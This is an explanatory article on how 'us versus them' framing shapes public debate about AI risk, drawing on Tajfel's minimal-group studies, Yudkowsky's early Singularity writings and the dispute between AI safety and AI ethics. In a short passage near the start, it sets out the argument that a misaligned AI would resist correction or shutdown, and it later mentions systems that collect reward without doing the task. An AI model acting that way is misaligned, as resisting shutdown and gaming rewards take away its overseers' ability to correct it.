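# "Us versus them" framing in public communication about AI risk

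## What is "us versus them" framing, and whom does it divide?

Us-versus-them framing presents an issue as a contest between groups of people, so that a person's view of the issue marks which group they belong to. In communication research, a frame is the choice of what a message emphasises and what it leaves out. One newspaper can frame a new data centre as a source of jobs and another can frame it as a drain on the local water supply, without either printing anything false. An us-versus-them frame emphasises who wants the data centre, who opposes it, and what sort of person would take each side. Social psychologists call the group someone counts as "us" the in-group, and a group that person counts as "them" an out-group.

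Writing about artificial intelligence (AI) often uses this framing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe how easily people who work on the harms of AI slip into describing one another in "binary, us-and-them terms". They worry about what political scientists call ideological sorting, in which opinions that could combine in many ways collapse into a few mutually exclusive packages. Scholars of conflict regard heavy sorting as a risk factor for destructive disputes.

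### What the warning about AI claims

Most of the quarrels concern the warning that advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Companies are building AI systems that do more and more of what people do. According to the argument behind the warning, if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually build systems that pursue goals on their own and outperform people at most of the things that give humans control over their surroundings. Nobody has a dependable method for making such a system's goals fit human ones. Researchers call this the control problem, or the alignment problem, and it is hard partly because people cannot write down what they want in enough detail to rule out every misreading. A capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction, because it could not reach its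 goals if people switched it off. The argument does not depend on the system being malicious or conscious.

People who accept the warning of an AI catastrophe, some of whom run AI companies, disagree about how likely it is and whether the remedy is more research or a complete halt. Critics reply that those giving the warning rarely explain how the catastrophe would happen and assign probabilities to it without evidence. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the wider dispute to whether people expect uncontrollable AI to become possible eventually or consider it negligibly likely, or impossible, in the foreseeable future.

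### How little it takes to make a group

Disagreements about probabilities often turn into contests between groups, though they need not. Experiments that the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues ran in Britain around 1970 help to explain why this happens. Earlier studies at boys' summer camps had shown that competition for prizes sets groups against each other. Tajfel removed the competition and nearly everything else that normally makes a group.

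Tajfel's participants were boys of 14 and 15 (Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, *Minimal Group Effect*). They guessed how many dots they saw on a screen, or chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy in private that his answers had put him in a certain group, such as the "overestimators" or the Klee group, but the answers had not determined his group. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) describes the assignment as random, whereas *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory* (Hornsey, 2008) says every boy in the dots experiment was put in the same group. In both accounts, the label revealed nothing about the boy, and he did not know who else had it.

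Each boy next worked through a booklet of tables, dividing money between two other boys identified only by code number and group. He could never give money to himself. The boys split the money more or less evenly when both recipients belonged to the same group. When the recipients came from different groups, the boys tended to favour the member of their own, although fairness still influenced their choices.

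The boys also gave up points for their own group to increase its lead. In an example from the online textbook publisher Lumen Learning, a boy might award 8 points to a member of his own group and 3 to an outsider when the same table offered 13 to each. His fellow member gets five points fewer than he could have, but finishes five points ahead of the outsider. Tajfel and Turner report the same pattern across several experiments, in which participants cared more about the size of the gap than about how much their own group won. Participants were also less generous to a pair of outsiders than to a pair of insiders, even though generosity to the outsiders would have taken nothing from the in-group. A follow-up in 1973 dropped the pretence about dots and paintings, and participants still discriminated when told openly that chance had sorted them.

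Tajfel and his student John Turner built social identity theory to explain these results. People draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, so wanting to think well of themselves leads them to want to think well of their groups. They judge their group by comparing it with another, which is why they may prefer a lead over the other group to a larger sum without one. Hornsey explains that when people are aware of a line between "us" and "them", they exaggerate both how alike the members of a group are and how much the groups differ. Tajfel and Turner write that in an intense conflict, people come to treat outsiders as "undifferentiated items in a unified social category".

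The theory predicts hostility between groups only when people identify with their own group and see the other as worth comparing with. In one of Turner's experiments, with 144 students, bias on some measures was stronger against a similar group than against a dissimilar one. This may be relevant when two groups that both want AI regulated turn on each other, though nobody in these studies was arguing about AI or any other public question.

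Later work suggested that the boys may have acted partly out of self-interest. Each boy's payment depended on what the others awarded him, so he may have favoured his own group because he expected its members to do the same for him. Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues (2016) review experiments that tested this in *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*. In one, favouritism disappeared when the experimenter paid everyone a fixed sum. In another, participants favoured the out-group when their money depended on it. But in a further study, the women favoured their own group whatever the payment rule. Durrheim and colleagues conclude that self-interest and group identity are too entangled to attribute the effect to either one alone.

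The study with the paintings included only 48 boys, all from one state school in Bristol, according to Neeson in *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination*, but the effect has held up outside Britain. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, tested 1,850 people and found favouritism in every country, though its size varied widely. The odds that a participant chose the generous option were about four and a half times as high when the other player belonged to the in-group. These groups were not quite minimal, since participants had first competed against a member of the other group for a bonus.

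It is uncertain how much of this applies to an article or a speech. The boys in Tajfel's experiments had almost nothing to go on except their group label. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of social psychology's classic experiments, faults the whole method for this artificiality, because outside the laboratory people also weigh merit, need and past dealings. Readers of an essay on AI can likewise weigh its arguments as well as take a side. People can also favour "us" without disliking "them". Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argues from laboratory and cross-cultural research that much discrimination comes from preferential treatment of insiders, without direct hostility towards outsiders. A writer can therefore appeal to an "us" without identifying a "them".

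### Where writers on AI draw the line

The widest "us" includes every human being and excludes only machines. Turner's later work, as Hornsey summarizes it, describes three levels at which people can see themselves: as individuals, as members of a social group and, most inclusively, as human beings. The division between humans and machines appears even in complaints about it. One critic quoted by Bristow and colleagues objected that everyone was discussing "some unknown machine entity" that would destroy the world, while nobody discussed underpaid workers or stolen data.

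Other writers separate those who understand AI from those who do not. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI gather, describes a familiar kind of argument between two experts. They agree that AI poses "real risks that the public doesn't understand", then accuse each other of wasting time on unimportant ones. This division is awkward for persuasion because it puts most readers in the out-group from the start.

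Another framing divides people who are worried about AI risk from people who are not. Bristow and colleagues cite a February 2024 *Politico* headline, "AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying". "Doomsayers" turns a belief about risk into a type of person, and "billionaires" identifies their backers. A June 2023 editorial in the scientific journal *Nature* contrasted present harms with future ones in its title, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The title mentions no group, but many readers in the field would have associated each concern with one. "AI ethics" had become a label for people who work on harms that AI does now, such as bias, surveillance and exploitation, and "AI safety" a label for those most worried about losing control of advanced systems.

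In much criticism of the AI industry, the out-group is the companies. Bristow and colleagues report that critics paraphrase the industry's executives as telling regulators "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you". This paraphrase portrays the executives as people who frighten the public for gain. When writers are concerned about national security, the out-group is another country. The LessWrong post names two American commentators, Klon Kitchen and Michael Lind, whose main fear is AI in the hands of "foreign enemies of the U.S., notably China".

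These divisions group people differently. The Munk Debate, a public debating series in Toronto, held a debate in June 2023 on whether AI poses an existential threat. The researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. According to the LessWrong post, LeCun spoke for the benefits of AI and treated its dangers as engineering problems, while Mitchell thought that job losses and disinformation deserved the attention that extinction was getting. LeCun and Mitchell are therefore on the same side if people are divided by whether they worry about extinction, but on different sides if the worry is about harm of any kind. Views on AI risk do not divide neatly by party politics either. Bristow and colleagues found people on both the left and the right who take uncontrollable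 AI seriously, and people on both who do not.

### How to recognise the framing

Us-versus-them framing differs from disagreement, criticism of conduct, and insult. When Mitchell doubted that AI could threaten humanity's existence in the near term, she made a claim about machines, which Bengio and Tegmark could answer with evidence. Criticism of conduct concerns what particular people or firms did. Bristow and colleagues report that some researchers suffered professionally for raising the harms of algorithms, often at companies that now profess concern about catastrophe. Anyone can check such a charge case by case. It becomes us-versus-them framing when a writer extends it from those companies to everyone who worries about extinction. An insult can target one person without dividing people into groups, as when a writer calls a columnist a fool. The framing can also be polite, as in "the public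 doesn't understand." Some labels, such as "doomer," both insult people and divide them into groups.

A sentence uses us-versus-them framing if it attributes a view or motive to a kind of person and agreeing with it means joining a side. After readers questioned the LessWrong post, its author drew a similar distinction, conceding that descriptions of positions needed to be separated from descriptions of people. The example was Mitchell, who did not fit the cluster to which the post had assigned her because she had said in an interview that existential risk was possible but less pressing than other problems.

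The test does not show whether a sentence is true. Groups do have interests, and a writer who mentions them may be right. Bristow and colleagues point out, for example, that talk of extinction can make a company's products sound powerful and help it recruit and attract investors.

Bristow and colleagues cite both sides of the argument over extinction. One piece they cite is a 2023 essay by Steven Byrnes, a researcher who takes the danger of uncontrolled AI seriously, titled "'X distracts from Y' as a thinly-disguised fight over group status/politics". The title meets the first half of the test because it attributes a motive, group status, to people who say that one AI problem draws attention from another. It is less clear whether the title meets the second half, that agreeing means joining a side. X and Y could stand for anything, and the title applies equally to someone who complains that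 talk of bias distracts from extinction. In 2023, though, the complaint often came from the AI ethics side, and a reader from that side could accept the title only by conceding that their own argument was politics, so for those readers it meets the second half too.

Emily Bender, a linguist who rejects the extinction warning but takes many other harms of AI seriously, wrote in the same year that members of the elite will probably not suffer from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". Bristow and colleagues present this as her side's explanation of why elites dwell on extinction. Read that way, it explains a belief by the kind of person who holds it. It also offers readers a side to join, "everyone else on the planet". It is us-versus-them framing on both counts, and more plainly than Byrnes's title is.

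Each sentence contains a claim that could be made without mentioning the groups. Byrnes could have written that attention to one danger of AI need not reduce attention to another, and researchers can measure whether it does. Bender could have written that AI systems harm poor and marginalised people first, and that forecasts of extinction leave those people out. A supporter of either writer could then dispute the other's claim without having to defend their own character.

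## How did early writing about the Singularity treat outsiders?

Much of the early writing about the Singularity came from people who wanted to bring it about. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) described how a small group could start building a machine more intelligent than any human, with a target date of 2010 and a preferred date of 2005. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book warning that such a machine would kill everyone, but in 1999 the technology he feared most was nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule. He expected it to lead to a war that could wipe out humanity, and he wanted a superhuman AI to be built first to prevent this.

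The Plan includes a chapter on "memetics", the study of how ideas, or "memes", spread. The chapter is in effect a communications strategy for winning supporters and avoiding making enemies. Yudkowsky wrote that no group yet opposed the project directly. He hoped to keep it that way, so he thought carefully about how outsiders would react. He also held opinions of some outsiders that his own advice discouraged supporters from voicing.

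### Keeping opponents from forming

Yudkowsky listed people whose reactions the group would have to worry about, including chief executives, Greenpeace, politicians, journalists, televangelists and "truck drivers who've lost their jobs". His easiest path to the Singularity needed only a few of them. Rich believers in Silicon Valley would pay for the work and sympathetic programmers would do it. Companies renting out supercomputers would either believe in the project or "turn a blind eye". Politicians would not interfere, television would not turn the subject into a fad, and the "citadels of technophobia" would be worrying about something else.

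This could last only while almost nobody outside a technology-loving minority had heard of the Singularity and believed in it. He doubted that it would, because he thought the idea was too powerful to stay within that minority. He thought that if his group did not spread it, someone else would, and hostile versions would follow, so the group had to get a favourable version out first.

He divided the work into three stages. Writers would first look for the few people the project needed, through outlets such as *Slashdot*, a news site popular with programmers, and the science-fiction magazine *Analog*. He estimated that it took at least 1,000 readers to produce one useful recruit. A "Silicon Crusade" would then try to convert the technology industry through magazines like *Wired*. The group would approach the general public last, and only when it had to or was sure it had the resources for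 a public row. If the Singularity could arrive without becoming a "public policy" issue, he thought "maybe" it should.

Keeping the public unaware of the project would have avoided dividing people over it, but it would also have denied them any say. Yudkowsky was open about this. He regarded the deepest questions about the Singularity, such as what goals to give the machine, as engineering questions, and wanted to leave them to the engineers who understood it. He argued that if supporters could settle these questions by vote, there was no reason why a government should not settle them instead, or why every television commentator should not second-guess the engineers. If legislators did intervene, he thought the group should be prepared to get around them by moving the project to Australia or China, or by continuing it underground with anonymous contributors.

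### Three kinds of document

When the group did address outsiders, Yudkowsky wanted its writers to match each document to how much the reader already knew. First-step documents were magazine articles, television interviews and any web page that outside sites linked to, and most of their audience would be new to the subject. Second-step documents were the websites that first-step documents referred to, and only people who were interested, entertained or horrified enough would read them. Third-step documents were everything else, for committed supporters and for newcomers who kept following links. He put the Plan in the third category, along with *Singularity Analysis* (1998), an essay in which he regretted writing only for people familiar with the issues.

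Yudkowsky also advised writers to judge an audience's "future shock level", the most advanced technology people were comfortable with, as opposed to the most advanced they had heard of. The scale went up to four, the level of the Singularity. A first article for readers at level one or two could discuss nanotechnology and AI, but should leave out "Powers", his word for vastly superhuman minds, and the prospect of intelligence being used to produce ever greater intelligence. He advised against presenting ideas more than two levels above the audience's own. He accepted that the general public might need a jump of three, because a writer could say very little about the Singularity below level three. More future shock made any reaction stronger, good or bad.

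Yudkowsky also wanted first-step material to be simple and innocuous enough that even a garbled version would not create "panic and opposition". He thought readers would repeat the highlights to their friends in the wrong order, and journalists would quote the exciting last paragraph without the argument leading up to it. He had learned this from an article by a friendly author and expected worse from hostile ones.

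This raises an obvious worry about honesty, which he answered with a rule he called "invariance under the whole story". A writer could leave things out, but the logic and emotions of the short version had to match those of the full one. Under this rule, a reader who later learned everything should not feel that the first document had been a lie, and a writer should never make a claim he did not believe or appeal to an emotion he did not feel.

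Yudkowsky believed that the Singularity might produce AI minds that would rebuild the Solar System molecule by molecule, but a newcomer might find it easier to accept a group of intelligence-enhanced humans making helpful scientific discoveries. He ruled out describing that milder future because he did not believe in it and the reader would eventually find that out. He did allow writers to stay vague about what form superhuman help would take, so that readers could imagine whatever they were able to accept. He thought readers who later learned of the stronger version would blame their own imagination and not feel deceived.

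That last step is doubtful. A reader may support scientific advances by enhanced humans and oppose the dismantling of planets, and the two differ in more than scale. If the writer knows which future the reader is probably picturing, and knows that the reader would reject the real one, then the vagueness misleads the reader as a false statement would. The rule protects people who keep reading much more than those who stop after the first article with a favourable impression.

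Yudkowsky also advised writers not to mention the supporters' mailing list address, or even that a group of supporters existed, in first-step documents. A newcomer reading a magazine article could not then tell that its author belonged to a movement seeking recruits. Information about who holds or delivers a view is called a source cue, and it changes how people receive the view. Leaving it out may well prevent a reader from thinking "this is one of them", but it also withholds something that many readers would want to know.

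He thought writers could present the exciting possibilities before the dangers, because people who care about a goal are more able to accept the risks of pursuing it. But he ruled out using that attachment to persuade anyone that there were no risks.

### Answering fear without mocking it

The Plan resists us-versus-them framing best in its advice on ridicule. Yudkowsky believed that people absorbed a fear of technology from the surrounding culture, especially half a century of television. He told supporters that complaining about irrationality or superstition would not overcome this fear, since nobody would give up their morality because a stranger told them to. He wanted supporters to offer moral reasons of their own, such as the chance to heal the world and the courage to face the unknown. Eternal life and limitless wealth were poor selling points, because the same culture had taught people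 to find them unnatural.

He allowed supporters to disparage one source of technophobia, bad television. If someone brought up the Borg, the villainous cyborgs of *Star Trek*, a supporter could reply that humanity should not decide its fate on the basis of bad television. He explained that people do not mind hearing this, whereas they have more respect for other sources of technophobia. Few readers would have felt criticized by the remark.

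In *Memetics*, Yudkowsky (2000) condensed the chapter into ten mock-biblical commandments, which he called suggestions, and posted them to a mailing list on 2 January 2000. In the third, he told supporters to use enough future shock that the audience would feel it, but not so much that it "runs screaming into the night". The sixth was to offer knowledge and an end to the suffering of the poor before offering immortality and wealth. Psychologists would now call this moral reframing, or arguing for a position from values the audience already holds. The seventh was not to "rail against superstition and foolishness", and the tenth was to say only what was true. Yudkowsky also wrote a guide, "Singularity Writing Advice", which circulated among supporters.

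Yudkowsky gave a practical reason for the seventh suggestion, that railing does not work, and did not suggest that the audience might have a point. In the same suggestion he described the objections as "reflexive pseudoreligious arguments", and in the fourth he warned against letting an interview follow "the script which a technophobe expects". A supporter who followed all ten suggestions could be courteous to religious people in public and still believe that they had no arguments worth hearing. The Plan is slightly more generous because it accepts that some people would oppose the Singularity for contradicting "deeply held moral principles", but it attributes the rest of the opposition to reflexes learned from *Star Trek*.

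The Plan also contains sentences that clearly fail the test for us-versus-them framing. On lost jobs, Yudkowsky wrote that "the doomsayers and slowsayers and Luddites always prove mistaken" because new jobs replace the old ones. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and the word is now an insult for anyone who resists technology. Yet he went on to concede much of what such people feared, writing that economies can adapt only so fast and that his own timetable could put enormous strain on them. He proposed speeding up applications such as educational AI and holding back those that would cause mass unemployment. A worried truck driver could have agreed with nearly all of this, but he would first have read that people like him are always wrong.

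### Who was outside the movement

Supporters of the Singularity had a name and rules of membership. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), dated the day before the ten suggestions, defined Singularitarians as "the partisans of the Singularity", people who thought it desirable and worked to bring it about. Believing that it would happen was not enough. Yudkowsky wrote that the principles were meant partly to make the community more cohesive and partly to let people say "Singularitarians believe" and have it mean something. He also insisted that joining was a personal decision, that nobody had authority over anyone else, and that members could reject most of the principles.

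One principle that Yudkowsky did treat as binding, "Globalism", defines "us" very broadly. Members must be willing to share whatever fate they expect for most of humanity. Someone who wants to be the first person uploaded into a computer and to leave everyone else behind does not qualify. Yudkowsky wrote that if people like that took over the name, outsiders would be right to call the movement Nazis. Globalism resembles what psychologists call a common in-group identity, a wider "us" that includes people who would otherwise see each other as outsiders. It covered the benefits and dangers of the Singularity but not the decision to go ahead, which the Plan reserved for engineers.

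The Principles are much harsher about people who want to restrict technology. Yudkowsky wrote that everyone at future shock levels one to four "universally despised" the Luddites, whom he placed at level negative two. He claimed that if the Luddites had got their way, humanity would still be sitting in caves "wondering if rocks were edible". This turned a scale meant to help writers understand an audience into a ranking of people. He also grouped regulators, alarmist journalists and saboteurs together, and said they all wanted to suppress cars, penicillin and the printing press. Tajfel and Turner associated treating outsiders as interchangeable with intense conflict between groups, but in 2000 hardly anyone was in conflict with the Singularitarians.

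Yudkowsky's treatment of nanotechnology shows that he separated allies from outsiders by their attitude to technology in general, not by how dangerous their work might be. He expected the development of nanotechnology to lead to "a planetwide and very short war", but he opposed any ban and urged supporters not to sabotage the people working on it. He reasoned that for everyone who loved one technology and feared another, someone else probably felt the reverse, and that if they fought, both would lose to organisations with less foresight. He also thought a law against nanotechnology would prepare the way for laws against AI. He was speaking mainly of fellow transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. A transhumanist building the technology Yudkowsky considered most likely to destroy humanity therefore counted as an ally, while someone who wanted to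 regulate it counted as a Luddite.

Gordon Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, a guide for newcomers from the same period, is gentler but still flatters the group. Worley wrote that many people get upset when others question their beliefs, but that Singularitarians "are different" and would explain their reasons or admit that they had no answer. This is an admirable standard for members, and Worley invited readers to look for holes in the group's ideas. But presenting it as a description of members makes open-mindedness a mark of belonging, and implies that anyone who reacts angrily to the Singularity is an outsider. Worley also wrote that the group was looking for people who could help, and was not interested in spreading its ideas to everyone.

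Worley asked frightened readers not to obstruct the project and suggested that they work on making AI and nanotechnology safe. People who did not want the Singularity might then be able to go on living much as before, while others were free to "transcend". His suggestion gave worried readers something to do besides joining the opposition, but they had to accept that the project would go ahead.

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected the conflict that Yudkowsky hoped to avoid. His 2005 book, *The Artilect War*, forecast a struggle between "Cosmists", who would want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would want to stop them, ending in a war that killed billions of people. Yudkowsky believed that well-chosen moral appeals could beat technophobia "hands down", whereas de Garis thought that stakes this high would turn people against each other however anyone wrote about them. De Garis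 also named the two sides before any fighting had begun, and someone who wanted AI for some purposes but not others, or wanted it much later, would not clearly fit either name.

The rhetorician Dale Carrico, a persistent critic of transhumanism, objected to making futurism an identity. But he called the people he criticised the "Robot Cult", a label at least as divisive as "Luddite".

### What outsiders made of it

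Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. Over the next decade, the institute shifted its focus from hastening the Singularity to making it safe. By 2010, people were debating whether donating to it would reduce existential risk, and its critics had a complaint that the ten suggestions did not cover.

*Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a LessWrong post by a graduate student in mathematics, argued that the institute's staff were putting people off the cause by making claims outsiders could not believe. Its main example was Yudkowsky's remark that, if a meteorite hit him, one colleague would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety" and another would have the task of recognising "another Eliezer Yudkowsky" if one appeared. Listeners could easily take this to mean that his work mattered more than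 almost anyone else's.

According to the post, a listener who finds such a remark absurd may hold it against the speaker. If the listener also knows that the speaker campaigns against existential risk, they may come to dislike the campaign too. The effect is stronger when the speaker seems to be claiming status. The dislike can then spread to people who never heard the remark, because they do not want to be associated with a discredited cause. On this account, the damage is the same whether or not the remark is true. The tenth suggestion, which asked only for truth and consistency, would not have prevented it.

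The author reported that most of the clever people he or she met in graduate school who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible. This evidence comes from one person's acquaintances, so it cannot show how many people the institute put off, or how many of them would otherwise have taken an interest. Carl Shulman, who also commented on the question, thought the institute had done the cause some harm but more good. The author still advised donors to withhold their money until the institute required its staff to be more careful.

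*Existential Risk and Public Relations* also reports a reply from Michael Vassar, the colleague who was to take over in the meteorite scenario. As the author understood him, Vassar believed that anyone driven away by such remarks was too irrational to be worth having. The author acknowledged that this might have been a misunderstanding. If the report is accurate, Vassar blamed the audience for any failure to persuade them, so no response from outsiders could have counted as evidence against the institute's way of speaking.

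One commenter on the post considered himself easy to win over. Yudkowsky and others had already convinced him that the risks deserved more attention, but he kept finding red flags on LessWrong, and he was sure many people saw them as a sign of "weirdness and crackpottery". He wrote that a large public website could not take shared attitudes for granted the way a closed circle could. The same objection applies to the three kinds of document. Yudkowsky had assumed that most strangers would read the mild version first, and had seen no point in toning down the advanced pages, but by 2010 outsiders were reading conversations among insiders.

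Other commenters argued about whether the community was a cult. One had looked at seven published cult checklists and thought the movement matched none. Another went through two of the lists and found several matches, including "us/them distinctions" that were "not open for discussion", and gave the example of religious belief, "a common whipping-boy" on the site. A third replied that LessWrong had discussed religion and judged it wrong, and that its members still valued the work of Robert Aumann, a religious mathematician. The two sides were partly talking about different things, because a community can respect a believer's mathematics and still make the believer feel like an outsider. A community that does this has followed only part of the advice not to rail against superstition.

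Yudkowsky was later treated the way he had advised supporters not to treat religious people. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer begins by saying he is astonished by intelligent people who believe "things I find preposterous". His two examples are Yudkowsky and Francis Collins, a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. The interviewer adds that an earlier conversation with Yudkowsky, in 2008, "didn't go well".

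Critics also had trouble avoiding the appearance of taking sides. In October 2010, someone who had published a string of posts about the institute wrote *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* on LessWrong. The earlier posts had come out around the time of the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, when its staff were too busy to answer, and the author accepted that supporters could reasonably have taken this as hostile. The author also regretted offering so little praise, and quoted the economist Robin Hanson's observation that people presume anyone who criticises one thing about a group to be against the whole group. Members may therefore see even a critic who wants the organisation to improve as an enemy.

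The institute answered a later critic more openly than Vassar, who had reportedly treated an outsider's criticism as information about the outsider. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critical assessment of the organisation. His position meant that his opinion mattered to donors. Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran the institute, read a draft and agreed that many of the complaints were correct, especially those about "past organizational competence". Where he thought Karnofsky was wrong, he said that the institute had failed to answer the point in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this reply as a significant mark in the institute's favour.

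In January 2013 the organisation became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The new name dropped "Singularity", the word around which Yudkowsky had once tried to build a movement. This is weak evidence that the institute was trying to change its image, because it had just sold the old name, together with the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a separate organisation in California. A year later, the 2010 post's author added a note saying that the post was based on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute. The author still thought the concerns had been legitimate, but said they had mattered less than the post claimed and no longer applied to MIRI.

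## How did AI safety and AI ethics come to be seen as opposing camps?

While Yudkowsky's institute was shifting its aim from hastening the Singularity to making it safe, other researchers were studying how existing software affected people. They asked, for example, whether automated systems treated some job applicants or borrowers unfairly, and who was accountable when they did. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the two fields to different origins. AI safety grew out of philosophical writing by Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and gained a technical agenda in 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed five engineering problems, such as systems that find ways to collect a reward without doing the task. AI ethics drew on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. When a system causes harm,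 safety researchers tend to suspect that someone specified its goal badly, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose goals it serves and which old inequalities it reproduces.

People in the two fields often had little contact, and some friction between them predates ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, one expert said that stories about superintelligence are easy to tell, but that this does not make superintelligence the greatest risk. The dispute became much more visible in March 2023.

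### The pause letter and the reply

AI safety and AI ethics came to be seen as opposing camps after the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others. More than 2,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed within days, and the total eventually passed 31,000.

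The letter combined worries from both fields, asking in one paragraph whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization. The "us" was everyone, and the closest to an out-group were the laboratories and their "unelected tech leaders". The first work it cited was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of ever larger language models.

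These four researchers did not welcome the citation, and they replied on 31 March 2023 through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including tools for identifying synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, and they described the letter's hypothetical risks as "the focus of a dangerous ideology called longtermism". Longtermism is, loosely, the view that people in the far future matter morally as much as people alive today. They wanted regulators to address the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

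They had a point about omissions, since the letter does not mention exploited workers, stolen data or biased algorithms. But their claim that it "addresses none of the ongoing harms" is too strong, because the institute had asked about propaganda and called for watermarking, which their reply also endorses.

The reply also meets both halves of the test for us-versus-them framing. It explains the letter by pointing to the organisation behind it, which is supposedly aligned with a future of space-colonising "posthumans", and it describes academics who are enjoying the AI boom as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". It places migrants, content moderators, artists and gig workers on the other side. A professor who had signed out of concern about disinformation would have seen their motives attributed to a philosophy they might never have heard of. The point about money has some basis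 in fact. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. Mitchell told the agency that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

The institute was more conciliatory in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published the same day as the reply. It called present harms "deeply concerning", said the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive", and told readers it was "OK" to think human-level AI was hype.

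Bristow and colleagues report that some people on the safety side dismissed AI ethics concerns as "pet issues" and gloated about their own press coverage, while some on the ethics side called the fear of extinction a fetish or a pseudo-religion. Readers cannot check every example, because Bristow and colleagues withheld some references, including the one for "pet issues", to protect individuals.

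### TESCREAL

The institute had listed eugenics among the technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused. In a footnote to their reply to the pause letter, the four researchers objected that eugenics was a real practice that had already done harm. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later made a much larger argument about eugenics in their 2024 paper, "The TESCREAL bundle", named for the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

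Extropianism was a libertarian form of transhumanism, and cosmists hope that humanity's successors will spread through space and remake it. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with limited resources, often by explicit calculation.

Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* sympathetically summarizes Gebru and Torres's paper. They argue that the seven movements share members, funders and roots in eugenics, and that together they drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of what people can. In their view, promises of paradise serve to justify building AGI, and so do warnings of doom, which are used to argue that only the right people can be trusted with the work. They would prefer systems designed for a specific task, because engineers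 can test those.

Some of their evidence concerns intellectual origins. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later, and contributors to an extropian mailing list in the 1990s ranked races by intelligence. They also cite funding from the investor Peter Thiel, who gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute and was an early backer of the AI company DeepMind.

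Much of this history is hard to dispute. Yudkowsky wrote the Singularitarians' principles and counted himself among the transhumanists. It is harder to infer from a shared history what somebody believes now. Globaia acknowledges that many AI researchers have never heard of these ideologies, and Bristow and colleagues note that even the label's proponents are uncertain how far AI developers endorse them. The label also covers people with opposite aims, such as Yudkowsky, who wants to prevent AGI, and Musk, who founded an AI company three months after signing the letter that called for a pause.

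According to Bristow and colleagues, safety researchers have called the accusation unfair. Some safety researchers and outsiders object that it treats separate ideas as one, and that preventing an AI catastrophe would be worthwhile whatever else its supporters believed. But one LessWrong commenter was willing to use the label, guessing that MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, would like "some sort of TESCREAList future" in which emulated minds colonise space. The commenter thought most people would be afraid of that future.

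Readers can check the history, but a critic who uses the label to dismiss a warning because of the speaker's intellectual associations is using us-versus-them framing. Bristow and colleagues suggest separating the general idea of AI safety from the version that Gebru and Torres attack, so that people who accept the general idea don't have to defend that version.

### Do future risks distract from present ones?

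Critics on the ethics side most often complain that talk of extinction draws attention, money and political effort away from harm that AI already causes. An essay in Scientific American accused corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". A more moderate essay in Noema argued that work on present problems would also help prevent later catastrophes. AI could contribute to millions of deaths without being superintelligent, for example if someone built a flawed system into nuclear weapons.

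Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the complaint into steps. According to the complaint, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions, and turns public debate and legislation towards the future, and these effects then leave present harms unaddressed. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for the first causal claim. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the increased worry about extinction. Even if talk of extinction did attract investment, some of the money could go to fixing current problems. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

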